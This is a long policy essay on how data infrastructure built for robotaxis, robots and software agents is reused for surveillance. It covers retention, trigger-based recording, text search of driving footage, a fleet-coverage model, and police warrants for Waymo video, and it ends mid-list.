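# How infrastructure built for autonomous systems comes to be used for surveillance, and whether regulating that infrastructure works

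## Function creep and what autonomous systems need around them

A robotaxi, or driverless taxi, turns a corner and passes a woman waiting to cross. Its cameras film her, its lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) measures how far away she is, and its software estimates whether she will step into the road. The car needs this data for only a few seconds, but the recording lasts longer. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company, tells European readers in its privacy policy that the data may include license plates and the faces of passers-by. People in Britain can send Waymo a place, date and time and receive about 30 seconds of blurred video from its exterior cameras, so the company does not delete every scene as soon as the car has driven past. The next day, the scene is probably still on the company's servers, where it might help to solve a burglary or settle an insurance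 claim.

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and acts for long stretches without a person directing each step. Examples include robotaxis, warehouse robots and software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as booking travel or editing files on someone's behalf. All of these systems need enabling infrastructure, which has five layers: sensors, data stores, networks, identity systems and computing.

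A Waymo car's sensors are interior and exterior cameras, lidar, radar, and microphones that detect sirens. Sensors have become so cheap that manufacturers put them in things that barely need them. *Materiality and Risk in the Age of Pervasive AI Sensors* (Stewart, Moss and colleagues, 2024) mentions a coffee maker with a small camera that recognises the type of pod. Data stores hold what the sensors pick up. Uber gathers street footage to train self-driving models and keeps the footage for as long as it needs to train and improve them, without setting a fixed end date. Networks move the data, sometimes directly between vehicles. In a V2X ("vehicle to everything") message, a car broadcasts its position, speed and heading by radio to nearby vehicles and roadside units.

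Identity systems tie activity to a person or an account. Most Waymo riders have to sign in with a Google account. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) examines a national identity scheme in China under which a tracing authority could identify the person behind a software agent.

The last layer, computing, consists of the processors that interpret the data, and their location strongly affects how easily the data can be reused. Many connected sensors stream everything they record to a central server, where all of it can later be put to other uses. At the other end of the range that Stewart and colleagues describe, sensors run a small machine-learning model on their own chip and pass on only an answer that is hard to reuse, such as whether a person is standing in front of the device.

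### What counts as function creep

The recording may later be used for other purposes, which is usually called function creep. *Public health research using cell phone derived mobility data in sub-Saharan Africa* gives the example of the driving licence, which began as a traffic safety measure and gradually became the card people show to prove who they are. Scholars used the term for years without defining it. In *The concept of function creep*, the law scholar Koops (2021) defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...".

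The "proper activity" of a system is what it is supposed to do, which may be much less than its hardware can do. A camera above a junction might be sharp enough to capture faces, but its proper activity is to time the lights. "Transformative" means a change in kind. A car park that adds a second entrance camera has more of the same, but if it lets detectives look up which cars came in on a given night, it has turned a billing record into a record of people's movements. "Imperceptibly" reflects the word "creep", which Koops associates with slowness, invisibility and stealth. Each step seems to continue the one before, so the change looks linear when it isn't. The change is "contestable" because the system has come to do something different in kind without anyone having debated it.

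A change can be public at every step and still be imperceptible in this sense. Markus Naarttijärvi's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) reviews decades of Swedish legislative papers on preventive surveillance, meaning surveillance of people before anyone suspects them of a particular crime. In the early 1970s Sweden allowed it against foreigners with suspected terrorist links whom it wanted to deport but could not, usually three people a year at most. Two official inquiries in the late 1980s refused to go further, one calling more exceptions "out of the question". After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and those in Madrid and London, the Security Service gained wider preventive powers in 2007, which the government defended by citing the old act as a precedent. In 2012 a further law let agencies collect past communications metadata, including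 where a phone had been, without court approval.

All of this was ordinary legislation. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) defines function creep as expansion "without an explicit decision", and the Swedish case suggests that this definition is too narrow. Swedish legislators made explicit decisions for forty years, but they mostly failed to acknowledge that what they were deciding on had changed in kind.

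Acknowledgement also separates function creep from ordinary innovation, which changes what systems do all the time. Koops is concerned partly with the new function and partly with the failure to recognise it as something that needs discussion. The term therefore describes how a change came about more than how much damage it did. Suppose a city council puts police access to its traffic cameras on the agenda, describes it as a new use and debates it. On this definition it is hard to call the result creep, even if the council decides badly. If the same access is introduced in an annex to a maintenance contract, it is creep, even if nobody is harmed.

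The new use is not necessarily worse than the old one. The public health researchers who offered the driving licence example count their own field's use of phone records as function creep, and observe that ethical worries are usually about moves from a context of care to a context of control.

### Whether creep is the exception

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the policy research group AI Now Institute, Arif Kornweitz argues that this vocabulary is misleading because developers build algorithmic systems so that they can be repurposed. A system that controls who may enter a workplace can also log attendance, or check whether workers wear masks and keep their distance. If repurposing is normal for such systems, calling each instance "creep" makes it look like a lapse and implies that the designers were otherwise in control. Kornweitz thinks this belief in control by design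 is what lets creep happen. Kornweitz also questions the word "proper", because the people whose interests dominate decide what a system is for.

Kornweitz's main case comes from the World Food Programme, the United Nations food aid agency, which keeps biometric data on aid recipients in a database called SCOPE. When the agency announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data analytics firm with ties to the intelligence services, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to the United States and retaliate. The agency said Palantir had no access to the SCOPE data. Koops's definition does not cover the case because no system had acquired a new function, and a legal limit on processing the data would not have reassured the workers.

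Kornweitz is probably right to expect function creep, because once a company has paid for the sensors and the storage, another use of the same data costs it little. But a handful of cases can't establish that creep is the normal condition of any algorithmic system, and the Syrian case is odd support for that claim, since nobody there repurposed anything. It does show that people react to what the holder of a database could do and to who the holder's partners are, which is a reason to care about connections between databases as well as their uses.

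Koops's definition still works as a test of which changes people should stop to discuss. Repurposing is common, but that doesn't settle whether a given instance is acceptable. The remedy Kornweitz reports is for operators to assess their systems regularly and either justify a new function or restrict it. Regular checks make most sense for people who already expect functions to change, so the two positions are closer than Kornweitz's tone suggests.

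The word "proper" remains a problem, though, because the company itself writes the document that states what a robotaxi's data are for. Waymo's listed uses include developing new products, personalising advertisements and complying with requests from law enforcement. Police use of the footage is therefore consistent with the company's stated purposes, but it differs greatly from what a pedestrian supposes the cameras are for.

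### Purpose, retention and the license plate reader

Data protection law addresses function creep through purpose limitation: an organisation that collects data for one stated purpose may not use them for an incompatible one. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires data to be collected for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) explains that any later purpose must be close enough to the first or have its own legal basis, such as the person's consent. Kornweitz objects that it is often unclear what counts as incompatible, and that police and intelligence agencies have mandates broad enough to override the rule.

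Waymo's policy does not specify how many days the company keeps footage before deleting it (the retention period). Waymo promises to keep personal information no longer than is reasonably necessary for its stated purposes, which include investigations, disputes and improving its products.

License plate readers show how purpose limitation differs from a short retention period. These cameras use software to make a searchable record of where and when each plate passed. One police department might set its readers to compare every plate with a list of stolen cars and discard the plates that don't match. Another might use the same cameras but keep every plate for a year, which would give it a travel history of everyone who drives through town, most of whom it suspects of nothing. Purpose limitation would leave that history in place and restrict what officers may do with it, so it works only if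 officers obey the rule and nobody rewrites it. A short retention period would instead delete most of the history before anyone could misuse it.

### How a use changes

A change of use needs someone to make it, and the routes differ in who that is.

- The state demands the data. Police serve a warrant (a judge's order, based on probable cause, that lets them search for or seize specified evidence) or some other legal order on the holder. San Francisco police did this to Waymo in April 2026 over a thief who had escaped in one of its cars, but the company had already deleted the cabin video, according to Carscoops' *A Thief's Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras Watching* (2026).
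- The holder discloses it voluntarily. In San Mateo, California, Waymo disabled a car and contacted the police about two 15-year-old passengers, as Neuman (2026), in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*, reported for the broadcaster NPR.
- The owner admits a new user to the same data. When Sweden's signals intelligence agency gained the power to tap cables crossing the border in 2008, the government barred the police and the Security Service from directing the collection. Naarttijärvi records that both could direct it from 2013.
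- Several holders pool their data. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* takes up a term from the scholars Haggerty and Ericson, "surveillant assemblage", for what follows when a prescription here and a laboratory result there flow into one store: a composite portrait of a patient who never knew that the pieces were connected.
- The owner sells it. Waymo tells riders in the United States that it may "sell" identifiers and online activity data to advertising partners, in the sense that California's privacy law gives the word, and that in a merger or a sale of assets it may pass on any personal information it holds.
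- A software update gives old hardware a new job. *Data Repurposing through Compatibility* (2023) argues for a broad reading here: a change in a system's data or algorithm can amount to repurposing even when its task stays the same, and should then prompt a fresh check against the original purpose.
- The law changes. American prescription monitoring databases began as a tool for prescribers. State laws then opened them to the police, and *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes them as criminal-investigation databases in many places today, with no change in the data themselves.

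The routes to surveillance combine, and a rule that blocks one may do nothing about another. A warrant requirement limits when police can demand footage, but it doesn't stop a company from volunteering it.

Naarttijärvi also describes how safeguards can weaken while a power's purpose and users stay the same. Sweden's 2007 act required "particular reasons to assume" that a specific person would commit a serious crime. An evaluation found the standard hard to meet, and from 2015 a "significant risk" was enough, with an even lower standard for people linked to a dangerous organisation. It's debatable whether this is function creep in Koops's sense, but it lets the state watch more people and attracts less attention than a new power would. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* similarly warns that if legislators widen the list of legal orders that can trigger the tracing of a software agent,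 a power they meant for serious crime could be used for administrative offences and civil disputes, and that no protocol design can prevent this.

### The evidence, and the question

Some of the evidence is data from infrastructure that companies built for autonomous systems, including robotaxi footage, robots' recordings, V2X messages and software agents' logs. It bears directly on the subject, but the record is short. The rest concerns older traffic and city sensors, such as streetlights with cameras, toll cameras and license plate readers. These are not autonomous systems, but they are relevant precedents because they also watch public space for a limited purpose and have been in place long enough for people to find other uses for them. The analogy is imperfect because a city can usually vote to remove its own cameras but not a private fleet.

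Precedents alone do not show that function creep has occurred in a new setting. *Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance*, a review of research on the Covid-19 pandemic, found 30 publications that warned of function creep or the related problem of mission creep. These warnings were largely speculative, based on what governments had done after 11 September 2001. Likewise, the argument that robotaxi footage will be repurposed as toll records were is a prediction until somebody documents a case.

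A model-level rule, such as a ban on face recognition by police, governs what an AI model may do or what people may use it for. Regulators can instead target the infrastructure by setting rules for what sensors record, how long companies keep the data, with whom they share it, and what cities may buy and install. Stewart and colleagues lean toward regulating infrastructure, and urge the people who design AI governance to cover sensors. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, focus on the model and want purpose limits to follow it. For example, patients may agree to share medical data for clinical research, and a model that researchers train on those data may later score insurance applicants or screen job seekers.

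Deleting footage does not change a model that has already learned from it, and banning one kind of model leaves the footage available to another model or a detective. Whether rules on infrastructure would prevent unwanted changes of use better than rules on models, or whether both are needed, depends on how data reach new uses in practice and what has stopped them from doing so.

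## Why self-driving cars and robots record more than their task requires

Police, insurers and advertisers can reuse footage only if somebody kept it, and a self-driving car could in principle drive without keeping any. Most of the reasons for keeping footage are defensible, and some uses of it make the car safer, so the recording is harder to object to than if it were careless.

### From the sensor to the archive

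Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidar units, 6 radar units and an array of external microphones (Waymo, 2024). The previous generation has 29 cameras, and The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* reports a 42% cut in sensors of all kinds. Fewer cameras need not mean less detail. Waymo (2026) attributes the reduction to a new 17-megapixel imager, which covers the car's surroundings with fewer cameras than 5- or 8-megapixel sensors would need. A pedestrian at the far end of the block probably appears sharper than before. She loses very little privacy from sensing alone, because it leaves no record.

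Perception software on board then converts the pixels and laser returns into a list of objects, each with a type, a position, a speed and a few likely paths. The vehicle uses this list to steer and brake. A pedestrian appears in it as a box moving at walking pace, so a company that kept only the list would know almost nothing about her. Waymo describes its systems as "not designed to use this data to identify individual people" on its help page *Cameras inside the car*. The Pamphleteer's *Trust Me, Bro*, a Nashville commentary from August 2026, reports that Waymo also says it does not use face recognition. Both assurances concern what the software does now, and the camera images still contain people's faces.

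The cameras produce too much data for a car to store all of it for long. If all 13 cameras had the 17-megapixel imager and took ten frames a second at one byte per pixel, they would together produce about 2.2 gigabytes a second, or 8 terabytes an hour, before compression. Engineers commonly handle this with a rolling buffer, a block of storage in which new data overwrite the oldest after some seconds or minutes. Waymo's privacy policy gives no length for any such buffer. If nothing of interest happens, newer frames overwrite the images of the pedestrian.

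A self-driving car copies its buffer of recent recordings to permanent storage when certain events, called triggers, occur. Typical triggers are hard braking, a collision, a call to a remote support worker, or an object that the software cannot classify. The saved clip includes the seconds before the event because the buffer already holds them.

Engineers want these clips because the situations the software still handles badly are rare. Waymo writes of "one-in-a-million events" that its cars regularly meet while driving millions of miles a week. A fleet that drives two million miles a week meets a one-in-a-million-miles situation about twice a week, so an engineer who wants a hundred examples has to wait nearly a year. According to *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024), developers have an incentive to collect as much data as they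 can because they must get errors close to zero, they find and fix failures as they turn up, and deep learning improves with more data.

Triggers are also more likely to permanently save footage of someone who falls over, darts out between parked cars or rides an unusual mobility scooter than of someone who waits at the kerb. As a result, the archive probably over-represents people whose bodies or behaviour the software handles badly.

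Crash inquiries also give companies a reason to keep footage of ordinary driving. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, sent Waymo an information request about cars that hit stationary objects or responded unexpectedly to their surroundings. It defines an incident to include any other case in which Waymo is aware of an allegation of such behaviour, and it defines the system under investigation to include data "on or off the vehicle". An allegation may arrive days later and concern a moment that set off no trigger, so a company that wants to answer it properly will want the uneventful footage too.

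Saved clips then go to the company's servers. Uber combines its radar, lidar and camera data with location and time information, and Waymo can evidently do the same, since it answers British requests by place and time. Bystanders lose the most privacy at this stage. A human driver would forget a passerby, and a single car's recording would show one moment of her day, but an archive of clips from many cars, with times and places, may show several. Curran and colleagues identify this pooling across vehicles as the point where driving scenes become especially sensitive.

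Waymo's cars also film while parked. *Les Waymo en stationnement filment le quartier*, a French summary of a week-long investigation by the Nashville Banner, describes a parked Jaguar that filmed every vehicle and person passing a church. *Across Nashville, Parked Waymos Are Recording Your Neighborhood*, by de Boer, puts the city's fleet at 50 vehicles and reports that their microphones also stay on while they are parked. According to Waymo's policy, the external microphones are there to detect sirens, and safeguards limit the collection of voices. A parked car needs some of this data because its software has to check that the road is clear before it pulls out, but it does not need to save footage of everyone who passes. The reports establish that the cameras run while the cars are parked, but not how much of that footage is kept beyond temporary storage.

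Raw clips are of limited use for training until someone describes what is in them, and models now do much of that work. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), researchers gave ten-second driving clips to a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, and asked it to describe the location, weather, road users and their motions. They then scored each caption on 1,024 common words and word pairs. They told the model to attend only to objects on the road and ignore the background. This happens to give people on the pavement some protection, but editing one sentence of the prompt would remove it. Captioning affects bystanders because it turns pictures of them into text, which is far easier to search.

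Engineers train the software on the labelled clips and can reuse them for each new version. They can also replay old scenes to check whether an update handles them better. Waymo lists mapping local roads and testing its vehicles among its uses of what its cameras and microphones collect. Because old clips stay useful, companies have no natural point at which to delete footage of bystanders.

Neither Waymo nor Uber sets a fixed retention period. People in Britain can ask Waymo to show them exterior footage or erase it, though requests may take 30 days, sometimes longer, according to Waymo's *Exercising your privacy rights*. They also have to know exactly where and when the car filmed them. The Pamphleteer calls this sort of arrangement a catch-22, because a passer-by has to note down the time and place of a recording to complain about it.

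### Searching the archive by description

An archive this large is of little use to engineers unless they can search it. If a car misjudges a tractor on a city street, for example, an engineer wants to find all the fleet's other clips of tractors, but nobody labelled tractors when the clips came in.

Older retrieval methods require researchers to write a rule that defines a sequence of driving actions, then search for matches. *EmbedAnythingAV* (2026) cites RefAV and STRIVE-D as the leading examples. A rule for "car turns left across a cyclist" finds only those turns.

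The newer methods replace the rule with a shared vector space. The best-known model of this type is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has one network for images and another for text, and each of them turns its input into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. During training, the networks adjust until a picture and its own caption land close together and mismatched pairs land far apart. Searching then takes three steps:

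1. The engineers run every clip or frame through the image network once and store the vectors in an index.
2. When someone types a query, the text network turns it into a vector q.
3. The software measures how closely q points in the same direction as each stored vector v, using the cosine similarity (q · v) / (|q| |v|), and returns the clips with the highest values.

*Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses the same method to infer a driving scene's attributes from those of its nearest neighbours in an index of CLIP embeddings. EmbedAnythingAV credits Shoeb and colleagues with the first system that embeds driving video directly with CLIP so that people can search it in words. *TraVEL* (2026) stores a single vector for each video. The researchers also train the model on the car's own path, which helps it represent manoeuvres, but a search needs only the video and a sentence.

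The published scores are still low. *SearchAD* (2026) is a test collection for rare driving images, with 90 classes such as forklifts, steamrollers and harvesters. Its main measure is average precision. To compute it for tractors, a researcher ranks all the images by similarity to the query. At each image that shows a tractor, the researcher calculates what share of the images up to that point show tractors. The score is the average of those shares. It is 100 if every tractor image ranks above all the others, and close to zero if the tractor images are scattered through the list.

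SearchAD tests eight search methods with a picture as the query, and their average scores over the 90 classes ranged from 3.98 to 8.31. The best method scored 31.34 on excavators, 25.15 on tractors and 0.29 on harvesters. The paper also tests written queries, and shows the top five results for tractors, cows, bus lettering on the road and cars with an open boot. Such a tool might be good enough for an engineer who wants a few more pictures of excavators, but it is not reliable enough to find all of them.

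This procedure works the same way whatever the query is about. "A tractor on a city street" and "a man in a yellow raincoat pushing a bicycle" both become vectors, and the index returns whatever lies nearest. General image and text models learn from captioned pictures, many of which show people and their clothes, so a user can search for the raincoat by typing a description. A rule-based search would need someone to program it first. The caption method is as easy to redirect, because an operator could change the prompt to request the clothing and companions of everyone on the pavement. Neither method names the person, but each clip also has a time and place, and a second clip may show the same raincoat outside a front door, which could help identify the wearer.

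This is an inference from how the tools work, and they may not do it well today. A pedestrian may fill only a small part of the frame, and a single vector for a whole video mostly reflects the road and the car's movement. A system like TraVEL may therefore be worse at finding a raincoat than a general model that processes single frames. Many people also own similar coats, and if the best method misses most harvesters, it will miss people too.

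The scores measure searches through a whole test set, but someone looking for a person usually has other information to narrow the search. One car produces 360 ten-second clips in an hour. A searcher who knows the street and approximate time can discard almost all other footage before ranking any clips, and even a poor ranking of a few hundred clips is a useful starting point. The time and location stamps, which engineers need to reconstruct a crash, may help such a search more than the AI model does.

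### How much of a city a fleet records

The archive can only contain places where the cars have been. A simple model estimates how much of a city that is.

Divide the city into S street segments, and call each drive along one segment a pass. Let p_i be the share of all passes that fall on segment i. The chance that a given pass misses segment i is 1 − p_i. If passes are independent, the chance that n of them all miss it is (1 − p_i)^n. Averaging over the segments and subtracting from one gives the expected share of segments that at least one car has seen:

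C = 1 − (1/S) Σ (1 − p_i)^n

In a hypothetical town with 1,000 segments, 100 main segments share half of the passes, so each has p = 0.005. The other 900 are side streets that share the other half, so each has p of about 0.00056. After 1,000 passes, the chance that the cars have missed a given main segment is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%, while for a side street it is about 57%. The fleet has therefore covered over 99% of the main segments and about 43% of the side streets, or 48% of all segments.

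| Passes | Main segments seen | Side segments seen | All segments seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 92% | 24% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 43% | 48% |
| 2,000 | over 99% | 67% | 70% |
| 5,000 | over 99% | 94% | 94% |

If a segment is a tenth of a mile long, 1,000 passes is 100 miles, which one busy car could drive in a day. A small fleet can see most of a town once. Kevin O'Keeffe and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from real taxi records in *Quantifying the Sensing Power of Vehicle Fleets*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2019. Ten taxis covered about a third of Manhattan's streets in a day, and thirty covered only about half because, as in the example, most additional trips went down the avenues again instead of reaching new side streets.

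In the model, coverage also depends on how long the company keeps its recordings. If the fleet drives at a steady rate, n is the number of passes within the retention period, so halving the period halves n. In the example, this cuts the archive from 1,000 passes to 500. Coverage of the side streets falls from 43% to 24%, while coverage of the main streets falls only from 99% to 92%. A modest cut in retention would mostly protect people who live on quiet streets. The company would have to delete recordings far sooner to reduce coverage of the main streets by much.

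The model's weak point is its assumption that quiet streets stay quiet. Mountain View Voice's *Nobody asked for this* (2025) reports that Ben Baum, who lives on a residential street in Palo Alto, California, counted about 50 Waymo passes in roughly an hour one Saturday morning, some in groups of seven or eight cars. The company's routing determines p_i for a robotaxi fleet, and it can send many cars down a side street without residents learning why. The passes were also not independent, because cars travelling together record nearly the same moment.

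Baum's count also shows that a fleet can pass a street often enough to more or less watch it. If each car had his house in view for 20 seconds, 50 passes would give up to 1,000 seconds of video, or 28% of the hour, while a parked car would have covered the whole hour. Someone could watch all the video from the 50 passes in 17 minutes, without needing search software.

Some engineers think cities should use this coverage. *Vehicle as a Service (VaaS)* (Chen, Deng et al., 2023) notes that the average car is parked for 23 hours a day with its sensors and processors idle. It proposes that moving and parked vehicles record a crime from several angles without the offender's knowledge, analyse the recordings together and send a summary to the police. The same cars could monitor festival crowds and warn of a crush like the one that killed at least 159 people in Seoul in 2022. This is a design proposal,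 not a working system, but it treats public safety as a standard use of cars that people bought for transport. The paper calls the result "a surveillance system contributed by its citizens". The plan includes incentives for vehicle owners but gives people on the pavement no comparable role.

### Whether the recording can be separated from the work

Data from robots on private sites follows much the same pipeline, except that a paying customer is an intermediary between the robot and the people it films. In *The Robot Is Not the Problem* (Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, May 2026), infrastructure consultant Mothusi Pahl writes that a robot manufacturer gets three outputs from the same sensors.

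The contracted deliverable is what the customer ordered. A crawler that inspects pipelines from the inside delivers a map of wall thickness and a log of defects, and a patrol robot at an electricity substation delivers reports of overheating and intruders. The manufacturer also takes training data from every machine in the field to improve its models, so data from a crawler in West Texas help crawlers in Alberta recognise welds. The manufacturer's accumulated record is everything its fleet has observed across customers, including which compressors an industry runs (identifiable by their sound), how heavily its transformers are loaded, how its sites are laid out and how people move around them. Customers can see the deliverable in their contracts and on their dashboards. Many sign away training rights in the same contract, and Pahl argues that customers have no default say in what the manufacturer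 does with the accumulated record.

Pahl's evidence for a market in that record is mixed. The stronger evidence is that Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot, has a consulting business that uses data from its test fleet and deployed robots. The company's fleet software, Orbit, is weaker evidence because the product page Pahl quotes advertises a single view of activity at "all sites", which most naturally means the customer's own.

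Pahl's stronger claim is that the three outputs are "architecturally inseparable in their basic default design". This is a claim about what manufacturers ship, since Pahl accepts that robots can do all their processing on the device and that the hardware for it is mature. In April 2026, Pahl reviewed the public documents of ten manufacturers, including Boston Dynamics, Knightscope, Tesla and Unitree, and found none that offers on-device-only processing as standard. The review is decent evidence of what manufacturers advertise but weaker evidence of what they do, because it relied on product pages and marketing material, with service agreement templates only where Pahl could get them. A large customer may have negotiated something quite different.

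Pahl's own advice also counts against the claim that training data is inseparable from the deliverable. Pahl advises facility owners to insist on one clause that forbids the vendor to train on their data without a time-limited, revocable licence, and another that gives them ownership of everything the robot observes. Neither clause would make sense if the manufacturer could not keep the two apart. Waymo, which is not among the ten, already treats some data streams differently from others. It records cabin audio only during support calls or when a rider turns the microphones on. It had deleted the cabin video that San Francisco police wanted in April 2026, and rides continued as normal.

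The argument works for perception but not for storage. A robot that moves around a building has to sense whatever is in its way, including people, and no contract can change that. Pahl goes further and writes that "every AI that perceives its environment produces a perceptual record". But the manufacturer decides whether that record is kept for more than a few seconds, through its choices about buffers, triggers and uploads.

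Manufacturers have financial reasons not to restrict the data their robots collect. The data improves their models, and better models help them sell more robots, which bring in more data. Pahl concedes that a manufacturer which restricts data at a customer's request holds back its own next product. Knightscope, whose security robots patrol car parks and offices, calls its products "Autonomous Data Robots" and says each one produces about 90 terabytes of data a year. Stewart and colleagues describe a related pattern in the wider sensor market, where companies charge little for the device and then a recurring fee for data analysis and cloud storage. Both arrangements depend on data leaving the machine. They apply to American manufacturers as much as to Chinese ones, so the ban on federal purchases of foreign robots that two US senators proposed in March 2026 would not change them.

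Separation may also reduce safety, though it is not clear by how much. Curran and colleagues suggest that cars could reduce camera images on board to labelled regions, such as road, vehicle or person, or obscure them before anyone collects them, but they list as an open research question whether this is possible without making the car perform worse. An investigator trying to establish whether a pedestrian had looked up before she stepped out would learn little from a region labelled "person". If the reduction in safety were small, it would be hard to justify the present defaults on that basis. If it were large, companies would have a good argument for keeping detailed footage of rare and dangerous scenes, but a much weaker one for keeping the rest.

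Pahl's remedies also depend on a customer who can negotiate. A refinery owner can demand deletion dates and refuse to let the data be used for training, and may do so to protect trade secrets, which would incidentally protect the workers. A public street has no such owner. The woman at the crossing has no contract with Waymo, and the passenger, who does, has little reason to bargain on her behalf.

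## Police use of robotaxi footage

When police want a Waymo car's footage of a pedestrian at a crossing, they ask the company, which can comply, negotiate, object or not respond. The pedestrian has no part in this and will probably never hear about it. Police have made such requests since at least 2019, first in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, where Waymo was testing its cars.

### The first warrants

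In April 2019 a Jeep hit a cyclist in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, and the driver fled. Phoenix New Times' *Chandler Hit-and-Run Highlights Tech Companies' Cozy Relationship With Police* (2020) describes the case from the police report. A camera on a nearby house had filmed the Jeep but not its plate. On 7 May a detective drafted a warrant for video from every Waymo van that had been in one square mile between 6 and 6.30 on the evening of the crash, and asked the company to look mainly for black Jeep Patriots. A judge signed the warrant, and two weeks later Waymo sent a clip of the Jeep passing one of its vans, but the plate was again illegible. The detective then sent Google a geofence warrant, which asks whose phones were in an area at a given time and was later challenged in court in the Chatrie case. Google had not replied by November, when the police suspended the investigation.

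Like the warrant to Google, the warrant to Waymo named a place and a time but no suspect, and the company had to do the searching. It is also one of the few public clues to how long Waymo has kept ordinary street video. Waymo still had the van's footage 25 days after the crash, although the van had no part in it.

San Francisco police's use of driverless car footage became public in May 2022, when a records request produced a three-page police training guide on the cars. Most of the guide covers traffic stops, but VICE's *San Francisco Police Are Using Driverless Cars as Mobile Surveillance Cameras* (2022) reported that it also recommends the cars as a source of leads because they record continuously. The guide adds, "Investigations has already done this several times."

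The department did not tell VICE when or how often detectives had asked for recordings. It told the news site Axios, in a statement reprinted in Route Fifty's *Autonomous Vehicle Camera Footage Could Aid Police Investigations*, that it does not use the cars "to surreptitiously surveil people". The statement is compatible with the guide, because asking a company for last night's recording is different from secretly watching people through its cameras, and nobody had shown the department doing the latter. The statement does not include the number of recordings requested.

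The Star's *Eyes everywhere* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation based on court documents, counts nine search warrants for Waymo footage in San Francisco and Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix, and one for footage from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The crimes ranged from burglaries and hit-and-runs to an attempted kidnapping and a murder. Ten is a minimum, because courts may have sealed other warrants.

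In December 2021, a robber shot and killed Ahmed Yusufi, an Uber driver. Detectives reviewing street camera footage noticed several Waymos passing at about the same time as a grey Dodge Charger that they believed the killer was driving. A sergeant applied for a warrant for hours of the Waymos' footage from that morning, and a judge quickly approved it. The probable cause was based on where the Waymos had been and gave no reason to suspect most of the people they had filmed. None of the Waymos had recorded the Dodge, and prosecutors convicted the killer without the footage.

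In April 2025, Los Angeles police also posted a Waymo clip on YouTube, asking the public to identify a driver who had hit a pedestrian and fled. Jeffrey, in *Robotaxis are quietly recording everything, and police are using the footage*, describes the clip as brief and grainy, and could not establish whether it led police to anyone. 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car* reports that the clip still carried the label "Waymo Confidential Commercial Information". Waymo can review a request before it hands anything over, but the label had no visible effect on what the police did with the clip afterwards.

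Two months later, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, demonstrators burned several Waymos, punctured their tyres and painted slogans on them. 404 Media (2025) reported that the company paused its service in that part of downtown. The demonstrators were apparently angry that police could use the cars' video against them. Neuman found no evidence that police had done so, so the demonstrators, like the Red Crescent workers in Syria, seem to have reacted to a possibility. However, some warrants are under seal, which makes the lack of evidence less reassuring.

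### When Waymo calls the police

On 6 July 2026 a Waymo representative told police in San Mateo, California, that two riders looked drunk on the cabin camera and were firing what appeared to be a gun out of the window. The car pulled over in a shopping centre car park, where about half a dozen officers ordered the riders out. KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (2026) reports police saying that the Waymo operator had told them the car was having issues and was disabled. The riders were the two 15-year-olds mentioned earlier, and the gun was a painted toy that shoots water beads. Police released them to their parents without arresting them, but a spokesperson told Neuman that charges might follow, depending on "what the video from inside the vehicle shows".

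No officer had asked Waymo for anything, so its practice of requiring a warrant did not apply. Waymo reserves the right in its privacy policy to disclose personal information to "protect the rights, property, or safety of Waymo, our customers, or others". It also tells riders, on a support page quoted by 404 Media, that its staff "may access live video during a trip" in urgent circumstances. Cruise told VICE in 2022 that it might also share information voluntarily if public safety was at risk.

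The call itself is hard to fault. The representative thought someone was shooting from a moving car, and a human taxi driver would have phoned the police too. The security researcher Bruce Schneier, whom Neuman interviewed, compares the cabin camera to a driver's rear-view mirror. That comparison is weaker for what happened next, because a mirror doesn't record video that a prosecutor could later base a charge on. The police spokesperson also said that the riders had every right to get out before officers arrived, but the operator had told them only that the car had a fault.

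Waymo did not answer Neuman's questions about the case, so riders do not know what makes its staff call the police. It could be gunfire, under-age drinking or a slashed seat. Alessandro Acquisti of MIT notes in the same article that some laws already require carriers to report certain dangers. He worries that companies might use these requirements as a pretext for collecting identifiable data about everyone, for purposes they have not yet specified.

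### Requests that led nowhere

In the San Francisco case described earlier, a burglar took an armful of men's shorts from a yoga studio in early 2026 and left in a Waymo. Waymo complied with the warrant, although some reports implied that it had protected him. The warrant came too late to obtain the cabin video, and Carscoops reports that faces in the exterior footage were blurred. The account used to book the ride gave police no useful lead either. The officer quoted in the San Francisco Chronicle's *Waymo getaway a likely S.F. first* said it was not unusual for criminals to order a service with stolen details or a burner phone.

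The police might have solved a burglary with Waymo's video if they had asked for it sooner, but Waymo had already deleted it. As a result, nobody at the company had to judge whether the police should get the video. The same deletion applies to video of every rider who did nothing wrong.

The records from the Phoenix area are closer to refusals. The Phoenix Focal's *Nearly Half of Police-Reported Waymo Crashes in Metro Phoenix Were Hit-and-Runs* (2026) reports that in 43 of the 88 Waymo crashes that police recorded there from September 2020 to December 2024, the other driver left the scene. Per mile, that is 2.4 times the rate for human drivers in the county, though Waymo may simply report such crashes more consistently than other people do. A follow-up article, The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026), describes officers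 in four cities who looked to Waymo for video and did not get it:

- In Chandler in 2023, a car hit a Waymo with two passengers inside. Officers asked for video repeatedly, never received it, and let the case go inactive.
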